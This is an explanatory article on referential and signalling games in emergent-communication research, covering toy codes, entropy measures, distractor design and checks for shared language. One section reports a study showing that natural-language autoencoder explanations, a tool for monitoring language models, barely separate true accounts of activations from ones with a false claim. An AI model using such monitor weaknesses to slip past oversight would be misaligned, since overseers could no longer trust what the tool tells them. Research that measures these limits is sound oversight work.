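# How referential games and message entropy test whether artificial agents share a language

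## What a referential game is and what sharing a language means

A referential game is a cooperative game for two players. The sender sees an item, called the target, and writes a message about it. The receiver reads the message and tries to pick the target out of a candidate set, which also contains wrong items called distractors. Both players win if the receiver picks the target, and both lose otherwise.

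Researchers mostly use the game to study emergent language. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, defines this as communication that artificial agents develop by interacting, without anyone programming it in beforehand. The symbols mean nothing when play begins, so if the receiver later picks the target far more often than chance, some link between items and messages must have formed. That link is the agents' code. Whether the agents also share a language depends on how one defines "sharing".

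### Lewis's signalling game

The game descends from one that the philosopher David Lewis described in *Convention* (1969). Lewis wanted to explain how words could have their meanings by convention when nobody had ever agreed on them. The first language cannot have come from an agreement, because people need a language to make one. Bertrand Russell, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007), found it hard to imagine elders who could not speak meeting to agree on a word for cows.

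Lewis resolved this difficulty with the idea of a coordination problem, a situation in which people's interests largely coincide and more than one arrangement would work, as long as everyone's choices fit together. Drivers, for example, can all keep left or all keep right. In Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls used to cut off after three minutes, residents came to expect that the original caller would call back. Such a rule can last without anyone having agreed to it, because each person expects the others to follow it and so does best to follow it too.

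Signalling adds private information to a coordination problem. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, give the example of Paul Revere, who had to prepare Boston's defences when only the sexton of the Old North Church could find out how the British were coming. One lantern for a land attack and two for a sea attack would work, and so would the reverse. The plan fails only if the sexton follows one rule and Revere follows the other.

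Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, gives the general form. Nature picks one of N states. The sender observes the state and sends one of N signals. The receiver observes the signal but not the state, and chooses one of N acts. Exactly one act is right for each state, and both players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 if not. A sender's strategy is a function from states to signals, and a receiver's strategy is a function from signals to acts. The signals have no meaning beyond what these two functions give them. (Lewis's own words for the players were "communicator" and "audience", according to *Communication and Representation* (2020).)

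An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Lewis called an equilibrium a "signalling system" if the act always matches the state. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, sets out every case for two equally likely states. Each player has four possible strategies, which makes sixteen pairs. Two pairs, the signalling systems, always succeed. Two always fail because the players follow opposite rules. In the other twelve, at least one player ignores the state or the signal, so the pair succeeds half the time. Huttegger also shows that the signalling systems are exactly the strict equilibria, meaning those in which a player who changes strategy alone does worse.

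Other equilibria are less useful. In a pooling equilibrium, the sender sends the same signal in every state, and the receiver ignores it and chooses the best act for the most likely state. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because the signal carries no information and the receiver would ignore a different one.

With three or more states there are also partial pooling equilibria. In Skyrms's example, the sender uses signal 3 for state 1 and signal 1 for both state 2 and state 3, and never uses signal 2. The receiver answers signal 3 with act 1 and anything else with act 3. If the states are equally likely, the pair succeeds two times in three, against one in three for blind guessing. The higher score reflects real communication, even though the signals don't distinguish state 2 from state 3.

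Lewis assumed that the players are rational and have common knowledge of the game. Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, as *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts, and this is the version that applies to machines. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a very simple learner as a set of urns. The sender has one urn per state, filled with balls that stand for messages, and draws a ball from the current state's urn to decide what to send. Usually, each success adds another ball of the same kind to that urn, which makes the sender more likely to send the same message in that state again.

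A pair of agents learning this way can settle on a defective code and stay there. Skyrms analyses the replicator dynamics, a model in which successful strategies spread and a limiting case of reinforcement learning. With two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to a signalling system. With three, a non-negligible share of starting points leads instead to a defective code with partial pooling.

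### One round of the modern game

A referential game is a version of Lewis's game in which the receiver's acts are identified with the states, as in *Reasoning in Reference Games*. The right response to state *t* is then to choose *t*. Most current versions also replace the full list of states with a new set of candidates in each round.

1. The experimenter draws a target and one or more distractors from a pool of items, which may be images or lists of attributes.
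2. The sender sees the target. In some versions it sees the distractors too.
3. The sender writes a message, which is one symbol or a sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary.
4. The receiver gets the message and the candidate set, in an order that does not give the target away, and picks one candidate.
5. Both agents receive the same reward, and the result shapes how they play later rounds.

*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016; usually cited in later work as Lazaridou et al. 2017) started the deep-learning work on referential games with a small version of the game. Two neural networks were shown a pair of photographs drawn from 463 kinds of thing, such as cats and apples. One network, the sender, was told which photograph was the target and sent the other a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100.

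Havrylov and Titov (2017) made the task harder in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*. Their receiver had to find the target among 127 distractors, and their sender saw only the target. But the sender could send messages of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000.

In *ReferentialGym*, Denamganaï and Walker (2020) name the main variants. A game has full observability if the sender sees every candidate and partial observability if it sees only the target. A sender that sees the distractors (the other candidates) can mention whatever sets the target apart in that round, while a sender that doesn't see them needs a description that identifies the target whatever the distractors are.

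Denamganaï and Walker also separate discriminative games, in which the receiver chooses among candidates, from generative ones, in which it reconstructs the target. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) treats these as two ends of one scale, because choosing from a set of every possible item is equivalent to reconstructing the target.

### How the agents arrive at a code

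Neural networks usually learn by calculating how a small change in each weight would change the error (the gradient) and adjusting the weights to reduce it. Discrete symbols prevent the sender from learning this way because the choice between *a* and *b* does not vary smoothly, so the gradient cannot pass back from the receiver. Two common remedies are REINFORCE and Gumbel-Softmax. REINFORCE makes the symbols in a message more likely after a successful round and less likely after a failed one. Gumbel-Softmax replaces the choice of one symbol with a smooth mixture of symbols during training, so the gradient can reach the sender. Havrylov and Titov used a variant that sends real symbols and uses the mixture only to compute the gradient. In their experiments, REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates.

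Language models can agree on a code without any change to their weights. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model play 200 rounds with eight objects, each red or blue, circle or square, small or large. The receiver chose among four candidates. After every round both agents learned the true target, and each new prompt contained the messages, targets and outcomes of the last 20 rounds. Some agents also kept a private notebook. Language models already have English words for colours and shapes, so they only have to invent a mapping from meaningless strings onto those categories.

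### Four things that sharing a language can mean

In the least demanding sense, a pair of agents shares a language if it succeeds at the game. Talebirad and colleagues use this sense when they write that consistent success means the agents have invented a new language. Success does show that information gets across, but not that the messages work like names.

Some of the senders trained by Lazaridou and colleagues used only two symbols for all 463 kinds of thing, and their receivers still picked the right photograph in 99 per cent of test rounds. If each symbol had stood for one half of the kinds, the receivers could have scored only about 75 per cent, because two random photographs fall in the same half about half the time and the receiver would then have to guess. The senders must therefore have chosen symbols based on the distractor as well as the target, somewhat as a person does when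 saying "the darker one". These agents communicated effectively without a symbol for any single kind of thing, such as cats.

In a stricter sense, agents share a language only if they consistently use one message for each concept. A concept here is a class of items that the analyst picks out, such as "red circle", and the agents may group items differently. *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication* (2022) scores how much a message reveals about the concept separately from how regularly the concept gets the same message, and notes that high performance does not require high consistency. The receiver can learn several messages for the same concept.

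Agents can succeed at a referential game without using consistent messages. In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (Mu and Goodman, 2021), the agents were right in 97 per cent of decisions about familiar shapes, yet the sender's messages for different red triangles varied widely. Consistency does not guarantee success either, since a sender that used the same message for everything would not help the receiver identify the target.

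How consistent the agents' code should be is also debatable. Havrylov and Titov found that their agents encoded the same content in several ways, which they likened to the synonyms and paraphrases of natural languages. Such variation makes a code harder for an analyst to read, but human speakers cope with plenty of it.

Self-understanding is a separate property, which an agent has if its messages mean the same thing to it when it reads them as when it writes them. People normally have it, but nothing in the game ensures that agents do. Lazaridou and colleagues' sender and receiver were separate networks with no shared weights, and the sender never had to read a message.

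Even agents that both send and receive can fail to understand their own signals. *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022) calls this hybrid signalling. In the two-lantern game, for example, agent X could send by the rule "one for land, two for sea" but read signals by the reverse rule, while agent Y does the opposite. X and Y would always understand each other, but X would misread its own signals, as would another agent built like X. In the paper's simulations, where agents chose their partners and learned from the results, groups of this kind were stable because each type kept returning to the type that complemented it.

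An agent can also understand itself without a partner. Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *VQEL*, train an agent to play the referential game alone, as both sender and receiver, before it meets a partner. The philosophical note *Convention for One* (2026) allows for this, arguing that a single individual can have conventions, which coordinate past and future selves. Two agents that have practised alone may still not understand each other. Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah start their agents from different random seeds to encourage different private languages.

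The most demanding sense of sharing a language is that strangers can use the code, which I'll call portability. This is also the closest to what people ordinarily mean by a language. Lewis's example is Welsh, which each speaker uses because the neighbours do. His definition of a convention is looser and allows a population of only two, so a pair of agents with a private code can satisfy it. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* uses a stricter standard that requires consensus within a population about how its members produce and interpret signals.

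Lazaridou and colleagues wanted their research programme to produce a language that would carry over to new situations and new partners, above all humans. Earlier in 2016, Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni warned in *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* that agents might develop an ad hoc code that works only for the game they are playing.

Repeated play between fixed partners makes that outcome more likely. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), for example, the speaker and listener can both draw on the full sequence of their earlier trials. A newcomer may not understand a shorthand that develops from this history. Varying the partners is one countermeasure. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) draws two agents from a population for each interaction and reassigns their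 roles, so each agent has to write messages for many others and read messages from them.

### Four measures, and entropy in bits

Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah evaluate their agents with four measures common in the field. Accuracy is the share of rounds in which the receiver picks the target, and it must be compared with the share expected from guessing. Active vocabulary is the number or share of allowed symbols that the sender uses at least once. Topographic similarity is the correlation between how different two items are and how different their messages are, so it is high when similar items get similar messages. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about either the messages or their meanings once the other is known.

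Conditional entropy can be measured in two directions. Concept-to-message entropy, H(M|C), is the uncertainty about the message that remains after learning the concept. It is high when a concept has many messages (synonymy). Message-to-concept entropy, H(C|M), is the uncertainty about the concept that remains after learning the message. It is high when a message covers many concepts (ambiguity). Of the four measures, only accuracy depends on what the receiver does. The other three require only a list of items and the messages the sender wrote for them.

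Entropy measures uncertainty, usually in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because one yes-or-no question is enough to find out how it landed. A fair four-sided die has an entropy of 2 bits, because the first question halves the four possibilities and the second identifies the result. In general, the entropy of outcomes with probabilities *p* is H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. A coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of about 0.81 bits, because its result is easier to predict, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

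Conditional entropy measures the uncertainty that remains after a hint. If someone reveals that the die shows an even number, two equally likely results remain, so the uncertainty is 1 bit.

Whether high entropy is good depends on how the sender chooses its messages. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019) points out that when a sender always writes the same message for the same input, more varied messages let it encode more about its inputs. But if the sender chooses at random among synonyms, some of the variety carries no information.

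### Four small codes

A toy example makes the measures easier to compare. There are four equally likely objects: a red circle (RC), a red square (RS), a blue circle (BC) and a blue square (BS). As with the four-sided die, a message must supply 2 bits to identify the object with certainty. Each message has two symbols from a vocabulary of four (*a*, *b*, *c* and *d*), so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible messages. Talebirad and colleagues give the capacity of a channel as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible messages, which is 4 bits here. A sender needs only four of the 16 messages, and four different senders might use the messages as follows.

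| Object | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Code 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle (RC) | aa | aa | aa | aa or cc |
| Red square (RS) | ab | bb | aa | ab or cd |
| Blue circle (BC) | ba | ab | bb | ba or dc |
| Blue square (BS) | bb | ba | bb | bb or dd |

Code 1 is compositional, which means parts of the message stand for parts of the meaning. The first symbol gives the colour (*a* for red, *b* for blue) and the second gives the shape (*a* for circle, *b* for square). Someone who knew the messages for three objects could work out the fourth.

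Code 2 uses the same four messages, one per object, but scrambles their assignment to the objects. A reader has to combine both symbols to recover the colour. The scrambling is only partial, because the first symbol still follows the shape. However these four messages are assigned to the four objects, at least one position will match colour or shape.

Code 3 names only the colour. It is a small case of partial pooling, with *aa* for anything red and *bb* for anything blue.

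Code 4 gives every object two messages, which the sender uses equally often. One is the message from Code 1, and the other is that message with *c* in place of *a* and *d* in place of *b*. No two objects share a message, so a receiver that has learned all eight messages can always identify the object.

The table shows only the sender's half of each code. A pair's success also depends on the receiver and the distractors. In Code 3, for example, *aa* is enough for the receiver to pick out a red circle when the distractor is a blue circle, but it doesn't help when the distractor is a red square.

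## Choosing the distractors and reading accuracy

Accuracy is harder to interpret than to compute, because the same code can score anywhere from chance to 100 per cent depending on how the experimenter sets up the game. Five choices matter most: how many candidates there are, how similar they are to the target, whether the sender sees them, whether both agents see the same picture of the target, and whether the receiver chooses among candidates or reconstructs the target.

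Code 3 from the toy example, which names only the colour, shows how the choice of candidates affects accuracy. Suppose the receiver knows this code perfectly and guesses whenever more than one candidate fits the message.

### The number of candidates

If the target is the red circle, only the red square can confuse the receiver. With two candidates, a randomly drawn distractor is the red square one time in three. When it is, the receiver has to guess. Otherwise it is always right, so its accuracy is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6. With three candidates, the red square is among the two distractors two times in three, and accuracy falls to 2/3. With all four objects as candidates, the red square is always present and accuracy is 1/2. These accuracies are the same for the other targets.

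| Candidates | Guessing | Code 3 | Code 3, rescaled for chance | Code 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |

The chance level for N candidates is 1/N, so an accuracy of 50 per cent is no better than guessing with two candidates but twice the chance level with four. A common correction subtracts the chance level from the accuracy and divides by the largest possible gain over chance, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. Corrected scores from different games are still not comparable, because Code 3's score drops from 2/3 to 1/3 as the candidates increase from two to four, even though the code and the receiver stay the same.

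The effect is much stronger in a larger collection. *Expressivity of Emergent Languages is a Trade-off between Contextual Complexity and Unpredictability* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2022) used 10,000 objects, each with four attributes that could take ten values. If a sender described only two of the four attributes, a random distractor would match the target on both in 99 of 9,999 cases, so a receiver with one distractor would be right 99.5 per cent of the time. With all 10,000 objects as candidates, each message would fit 100 of them, and the receiver would be right 1 per cent of the time.

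Guo and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks with candidate sets ranging from 2 to 10,000 objects and recorded the message each sender gave every object. They then trained new receivers on 90 per cent of these object-message pairs, again varying the size of the candidate set, and tested them on the remaining 10 per cent. The results below are averages over six runs.

| Candidates when the code formed | Accuracy with 2 candidates | With 100 | With 10,000 |
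|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 98.1% | 70.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 80.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 78.3% |

These codes would seem almost equally good in a test with two candidates, but one of them is nearly useless with 10,000. Its accuracy is then 5.7 per cent, though this is still far above the chance level of 0.01 per cent.

The number of candidates therefore determines how hard the test is and, during training, also shapes the code. Guo and colleagues attribute the training effect to two opposing pressures. A larger candidate set is more likely to include something very similar to the target, so the message has to carry finer detail. But a larger set also changes less from one pass through the training data to the next, because it already contains much of the collection, and more predictable distractors give the sender less reason to describe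 the target fully.

To isolate the second pressure, they compared candidate sets that changed during training with sets that stayed fixed. Codes formed with ten changing candidates scored 31.9 per cent in the 10,000-candidate test, against 18.8 per cent for codes formed with ten fixed ones. The best codes came from games with between 1,000 and 5,000 candidates, and the paper recommends using more than 1,000 candidates for a large collection or more than a tenth of the items for a small one. The best codes scored only about two points higher than those formed with all 10,000 candidates, but codes formed with very few candidates scored far lower.

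### The similarity of the distractors

The average of 5/6 for Code 3 with two candidates combines two very different results. The receiver scores 1 when the distractor differs from the target in colour, but 1/2 when it differs only in shape, because the receiver then has to guess. An experimenter could report either figure for the same pair of agents, depending on which distractors they chose.

Adding random distractors is an indirect way of adding ones similar to the target. In the collection of 10,000 objects, only 36 differ from a given target in a single attribute. With one random distractor, about 1 round in 278 includes such an object. With 99, about 30 per cent of rounds include at least one, and with 999, about 98 per cent do. Choosing similar distractors deliberately is often simpler.

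In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) varied the distractors in a game played with photographs. They trained separate pairs of agents on four versions of the game, each with nine distractors, and ran each version five times. In one version, the distractors came from anywhere in the collection. In another, each distractor came from a different category, and none came from the target's category. The two harder versions drew distractors from the same broad category as the target (a cow when the target was a giraffe) or from exactly the same category (another giraffe).

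| Distractors | Accuracy with 2 candidates | With 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 96.9% | 80.2% |
| Different categories | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Same broad category | 96.4% | 77.4% |
| Same category | 93.6% | 70.5% |

The most similar distractors lowered the agents' accuracy by about three points with two candidates and by almost ten points with ten. Each pair played the kind of game it had trained for, so these figures combine the difficulty of the distractors with the effect of training on them. Agents that had trained only on random distractors would probably lose more accuracy when they had to tell two giraffes apart.

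Similar distractors can also fail to reveal an ambiguous code. Suppose a sender wrote *aa* for the red circle and the blue square, and *bb* for the red square and the blue circle. In this crossed code, each message covers two objects that share neither colour nor shape. If the distractor differs from the target in just one attribute, it always belongs to the other message, so the receiver scores 100 per cent. The score falls to 1/2 only when the distractor differs in both colour and shape. With a random distractor, the crossed code scores 5/6, the same as Code 3.

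*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in general terms. If every distractor has the same label as the target, as when all the candidates are giraffes, the sender does best by using different messages for items with that label. The messages will then reveal little about the label. Similar distractors should therefore supplement random ones rather than replace them.

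### What the sender sees

A sender that also sees the distractors can succeed with messages that do not stand for any item. Suppose the sender and receiver in the toy example rank the four objects in the same order: red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square. When two candidates are shown, the sender writes *aa* if the target comes earlier in the ranking and *bb* if it comes later. The receiver always picks the target. But the message for the red square is *bb* beside a red circle and *aa* beside a blue object, so neither message means "red square" or anything else about a single object.

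A rule of this kind would explain why Lazaridou and colleagues' two-symbol senders succeeded. The ranking could also depend on any quantity that both networks can calculate from an image, even one unrelated to cats or apples.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, tested this possibility by rebuilding the game and feeding the agents noise. As in the original, the sender saw both images and sent one symbol, here from a vocabulary of 100. A separate image-recognition network converted each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, which both agents received. Once the agents were trained, the experimenters replaced these lists with random numbers, which depicted no objects. Agents that had trained on identical pictures still picked the right "image" 95 per cent of the time, when chance was 50 per cent.

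In a second version of the game, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same kinds of thing, such as two different beavers. This should have forced them to communicate about beavers rather than the details of one photograph. This version was much harder to learn, and only 19 of 100 training runs succeeded, compared with 96 of 100 for identical pictures. The table shows how the best agents from each version did in each test.

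| Training | Same pictures | Different pictures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Even the agents that had trained on different pictures did better on noise than on the task they had trained for. Bouchacourt and Baroni also measured how similar images were to one another inside each network. After training on identical pictures, the similarities in the sender and receiver matched almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98), but they matched those in the original image data only weakly (0.33). Two photographs of avocados that were close together in the original data ended up far apart in the networks, while a telephone and a cabin in a field ended up close together.

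They concluded that the agents compared low-level properties of the two images. As further evidence, they showed the sender 1,000 pairs of noise images twice, with a different member of the pair as the target each time. The most likely symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of pairs. This result fits a sender that ranks the two images, but a sender that ignored the distractor and spread the images evenly over 100 symbols would also change its symbol about 99 per cent of the time. Keeping the target and replacing the distractor would be more informative, because only a sender that uses the distractor would then change its message.

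### Whether both agents see the same picture

Agents can still use low-level codes when the distractors are hidden from the sender. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) suggests that agents could easily win without recognising any object by hashing the raw content of an image, perhaps even its pixels. A hash is a short label computed from data without regard to what the data represent. If both agents see exactly the same picture, they can compute the same hash.

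Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, tested this with a sender that saw only the target. The sender sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver had to find the target among 128 photographs, so chance accuracy was 0.8 per cent. In some pairs, both agents saw identical pictures during training. For other pairs, the experimenters randomly cropped, recoloured or blurred each agent's copy. All pairs then played with unaltered pictures: new photographs from familiar categories, photographs from 80 categories that neither agent had seen, and noise.

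| Pictures in training | Familiar categories | New categories | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Separately altered | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |

The agents trained on identical pictures relied on something other than the objects in them, but only the test on noise showed this. Judged on photographs alone, these agents seemed to have the better code, and their accuracy barely dropped on new categories. When sender and receiver also shared their image-processing network, accuracy on noise rose to 84.7 per cent.

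The agents that trained on altered pictures scored lower on photographs but failed completely on noise, as expected of agents that talk about visible objects. Dessì and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the symbols with the photographs' category labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association was 0.58 for the altered pictures and 0.50 for the identical ones. The difference was clearer with a shared image-processing network, where the association was 0.56 for altered pictures and not significant for identical ones.

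Success on noise is thus strong evidence that a code depends on low-level properties, but failure does not show that the symbols stand for familiar concepts. Some symbols in this experiment covered recognisable groups, such as birds on branches, while others covered looser ones, such as objects that glow in the dark.

### Choosing the target or reconstructing it

A reconstructing receiver sees no candidates, but researchers can still give it an accuracy score. *CtD* (2026) does this by treating the candidate closest to the reconstruction as the receiver's choice. This makes the two kinds of agent comparable on the same test, although they learn different things during training.

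Ben Zion and colleagues analyse this difference with a property they call semantic consistency. A code is semantically consistent if two items that share a message are, on average, more alike than two items drawn at random. Human words usually meet this condition, since two things called "cat" are more alike than two random things.

The authors prove that a code can be optimal for choosing among random candidates without being semantically consistent. The reason is simple. A receiver that knows the code eliminates every candidate that would have had a different message and guesses among the rest. Its success depends only on how many distractors share the target's message. With one distractor, drawn independently of the target, the sender should minimise

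Σ P(m)²,

where P(m) is the share of items that get message *m*. This sum is the probability that two random items have the same message. It is 1/2 for two equally common messages and 1/10 for ten. Nothing in the formula depends on which items share a message, so the sender could assign items to messages at random, provided that every message ended up equally common.

Code 3 and the crossed code had the same accuracy in the choosing game with random distractors, but they score differently in reconstruction if the penalty depends on distance. Suppose the colour and shape of the toy objects are each 0 or 1, and the penalty is the squared distance between the reconstruction and the target. When the receiver of Code 3 reads *aa*, its best answer is a red object halfway between a circle and a square. The colour is right and the shape is off by 1/2, so the average penalty is 1/4. The crossed code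 gives opposite objects the same message, so its receiver's best answer is halfway between the two values of both colour and shape, for a penalty of 1/2. A receiver with no message would do equally well.

Ben Zion and colleagues prove that every optimal code for distance-based reconstruction is semantically consistent, as long as the receiver can learn any mapping from messages to outputs and the sender can use at least one consistent code. The result depends on scoring reconstructions by distance. If they are scored only as right or wrong, Code 3 and the crossed code both score 1/2 again, and grouping similar objects gives the sender no advantage.

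Their experiments used simple pictures of shapes and handwritten digits. Messages had four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, and the choosing agents trained with 40 distractors. All agents then took the same test with 41 candidates, where chance accuracy is about 2.4 per cent. The consistency measure compared how much images that shared a message varied with how much they varied when regrouped at random.

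| Images and training | Accuracy | Variation within messages, compared with random grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, choosing | 62.0% | 18% lower |
| Shapes, reconstructing | 31.6% | 48% lower |
| Digits, choosing | 78.8% | 31% lower |
| Digits, reconstructing | 88.0% | 64% lower |

On the shapes, the choosing agents had almost twice the accuracy of the reconstructing agents but much less coherent messages. On the digits, the reconstructing agents had both higher accuracy and more coherent messages. The theorem shows that high accuracy in the choosing game cannot rule out arbitrary groupings. It does not predict that trained networks will produce them, and the choosing agents' messages still grouped similar images to some extent.

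Other evidence favours reconstruction. *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication* (2020) found that codes from reconstruction games carried over to new games better than codes from referential games did. This is probably because a reconstruction message has to describe the whole target, whereas a receiver choosing among candidates needs only enough information to exclude the distractors. Games whose target is a set of items or a concept also require more general messages.

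### When the distractors differ in one claim

A message that allows accurate reconstruction may still fail to separate close alternatives. Denamganaï (2026) makes this point in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, which examines a tool for inspecting language models. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A natural language autoencoder uses two more models. One writes an English explanation of an activation, and the other rebuilds the activation from that explanation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

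The explanations are supposed to help people oversee the original model, so a reader must be able to tell a true account of an activation from a false one, which amounts to choosing among candidates. Denamganaï argues that training does not make the explanations suitable for this task, because it never requires them to rule out a false alternative.

The experiment used one publicly released pair of models and activations from 40 conversations. It treated each explanation as the true description of its activation and compared it with up to eight distractors. The model that rebuilds activations replaced the human reader. It converted each description into an activation, and one description ranked above another if its activation was closer in direction to the real one.

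The true explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of activations from other conversations. For a harder test, another language model edited the true explanation to make one claim false. In one case, it replaced "trademark" with "copyright" in a statement about the user's field and left the other eight claims unchanged. The true explanation won only 60.2 per cent of comparisons with these edited versions, where chance is 50 per cent. That average over 35 conversations has a standard error of 6.7 points and a 95 per cent interval of 47.1 to 72.8 per cent, so the result is compatible with guessing.

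Denamganaï counted pairwise wins because their chance level is always 1/2. The chance level for ranking the true account first in the whole line-up depends on the number of rivals and is 1/9 with eight. It would have varied here because many line-ups had fewer than eight usable rivals.

The result was poor because a false claim had little effect on the reconstruction. Making one claim false increased the angle between the rebuilt and the real activation by an average of 0.06 degrees, while substituting an account of another conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the stand-in reader was more sensitive to new wording than to a false claim.

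Two checks ruled out simpler explanations. The edited accounts were still readable. They led the stand-in reader to the right activation among 40 in 94.9 per cent of cases, compared with 95.0 per cent for the originals. The two models also had not developed a private dialect that an outsider's wording would disrupt. When an outside model reworded the accounts without changing their meaning, the median shift in the reconstruction was only 2.1 per cent of the distance to another activation's account.

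The comparisons may weakly favour true accounts over false ones. The true account won between 48 and 51 per cent of comparisons against accounts in which the experimenter had mechanically swapped single words, without making sure that any claim became false. It did somewhat better against accounts that contained a false claim, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

The study covers a single released pair of models, so the result may not hold for others. It also used a stand-in for a human reader. Denamganaï argues that this gives the tool an advantage, because the stand-in trained with the model that writes the explanations and can compare each explanation with the real activation, which a person never sees. But a person might notice a false claim that hardly affects the reconstruction. A different way of reading the stand-in's output might also do better. In a separate test, a small additional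 classifier distinguished original explanations from superficially altered ones 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 53.3 per cent for the closeness measure. Whether the classifier would also detect false claims is unknown.

The study also assumes that the original explanation is true and that an edited claim is false if nothing in the conversation supports it. It therefore tests only claims that someone could check by reading the conversation, and not claims about what the model plans or intends, which matter most for oversight. Within these limits, the two results show how much accuracy depends on the distractors, because the same explanations scored 100 per cent with one set and 60 per cent with the other.

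### A procedure for testing accuracy

Four steps make an accuracy figure much more informative.

1. **Report the chance level.** For N candidates this is 1/N, provided that only the message distinguishes the target. It is worth measuring the level too, by giving the receiver messages without useful information. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, agents that communicated at random scored 54.3 per cent with two candidates and 13.6 per cent with ten, slightly more than the expected 50 and 10 per cent. A measured baseline is especially important for language models, which may exploit the candidate set itself. Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization in a Referential Game*, accordingly compare their results with a baseline that they measured without a shared codebook.

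2. **Vary the number of candidates.** Keep the trained agents the same and test them with, for example, 2, 10 and 100 candidates and, if possible, the whole collection. The last test has a useful interpretation. If all items are equally likely and each always gets the same message, the best possible accuracy is the number of distinct messages divided by the number of items. For Code 3 this is 2/4. The codes that Guo and colleagues trained with two candidates had an average of 2,872 messages for 10,000 objects, which limits accuracy to about 29 per cent. The new receivers reached only 5.7 per cent, so they must also have had trouble interpreting messages for unfamiliar objects.

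3. **Add distractors that differ in one attribute.** Report the results for each attribute separately. Code 3 would score 100 per cent for colour and 50 per cent for shape, which identifies the missing information at once. Keep some distractors that differ in several attributes, since the crossed code fails only on those.

4. **Test on held-out items.** State which agent has not seen them before. Guo and colleagues withheld objects only from the new receiver, whereas the new categories of Dessì and colleagues were unfamiliar to both agents. If the items are images, include noise as well. The agents that Dessì and colleagues trained on identical pictures scored 90.8 per cent on new categories, and only their 43.4 per cent on noise exposed the low-level code.

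## Checking that both agents use the same language

Two agents with high accuracy have a working convention, but each may write in one code and read in another, which is called hybrid signalling. To check for this, experimenters remove or shuffle the messages, swap the agents' roles, pair an agent with a copy of itself, and pair it with an agent from a separate training run.

The codes from the toy example show how much the first two checks can miss. Suppose agent X writes in Code 1 but reads in Code 2, while agent Y writes in Code 2 and reads in Code 1. All four objects are candidates in every round, so guessing would score 25 per cent on average. X and Y score 100 per cent whichever of them sends.

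### Removing or shuffling the messages

Experimenters can test whether the receiver relies on the message by replacing it in every round with either a blank message or a real one from another round. In both cases, X and Y's accuracy falls to 25 per cent, the level of guessing. If a pair's accuracy stays above that level, the receiver is getting information about the target from something other than the message.

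A fall in accuracy is weaker evidence when the receiver has other information to use. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, warn against cutting the channel only at test time. Neural networks are sensitive to inputs unlike those they trained on, so replacing messages with blanks can make them fail even if the messages contained nothing useful. It is safer to compare the agents with others trained without a channel from the start. Shuffling the messages partly avoids this problem because the receiver still gets messages of a familiar kind.

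*Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019) compares agents that exchange messages with agents trained without them, which is safer than comparing the first group with guessing. In the game, one agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools. They exchange single symbols until one of them picks a tool, and both win if it is the better tool for that fruit. Guessing succeeds about 50 per cent of the time. Agents with messages reached 97.4 per cent, but agents trained without them reached 88.5 per cent, largely because some tools suit most fruit. The messages therefore added about 9 points, whereas a comparison with guessing would suggest 47.

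Even the agents that could not exchange messages communicated a little, because an agent could learn something about the tools from whether its partner ended the game or let it continue.

### Signalling without listening

Lowe and colleagues distinguish two properties that a working channel needs. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message makes it behave differently than a blank message would. Their experiment produced positive signalling without positive listening, although one might expect no agent to signal without a listener.

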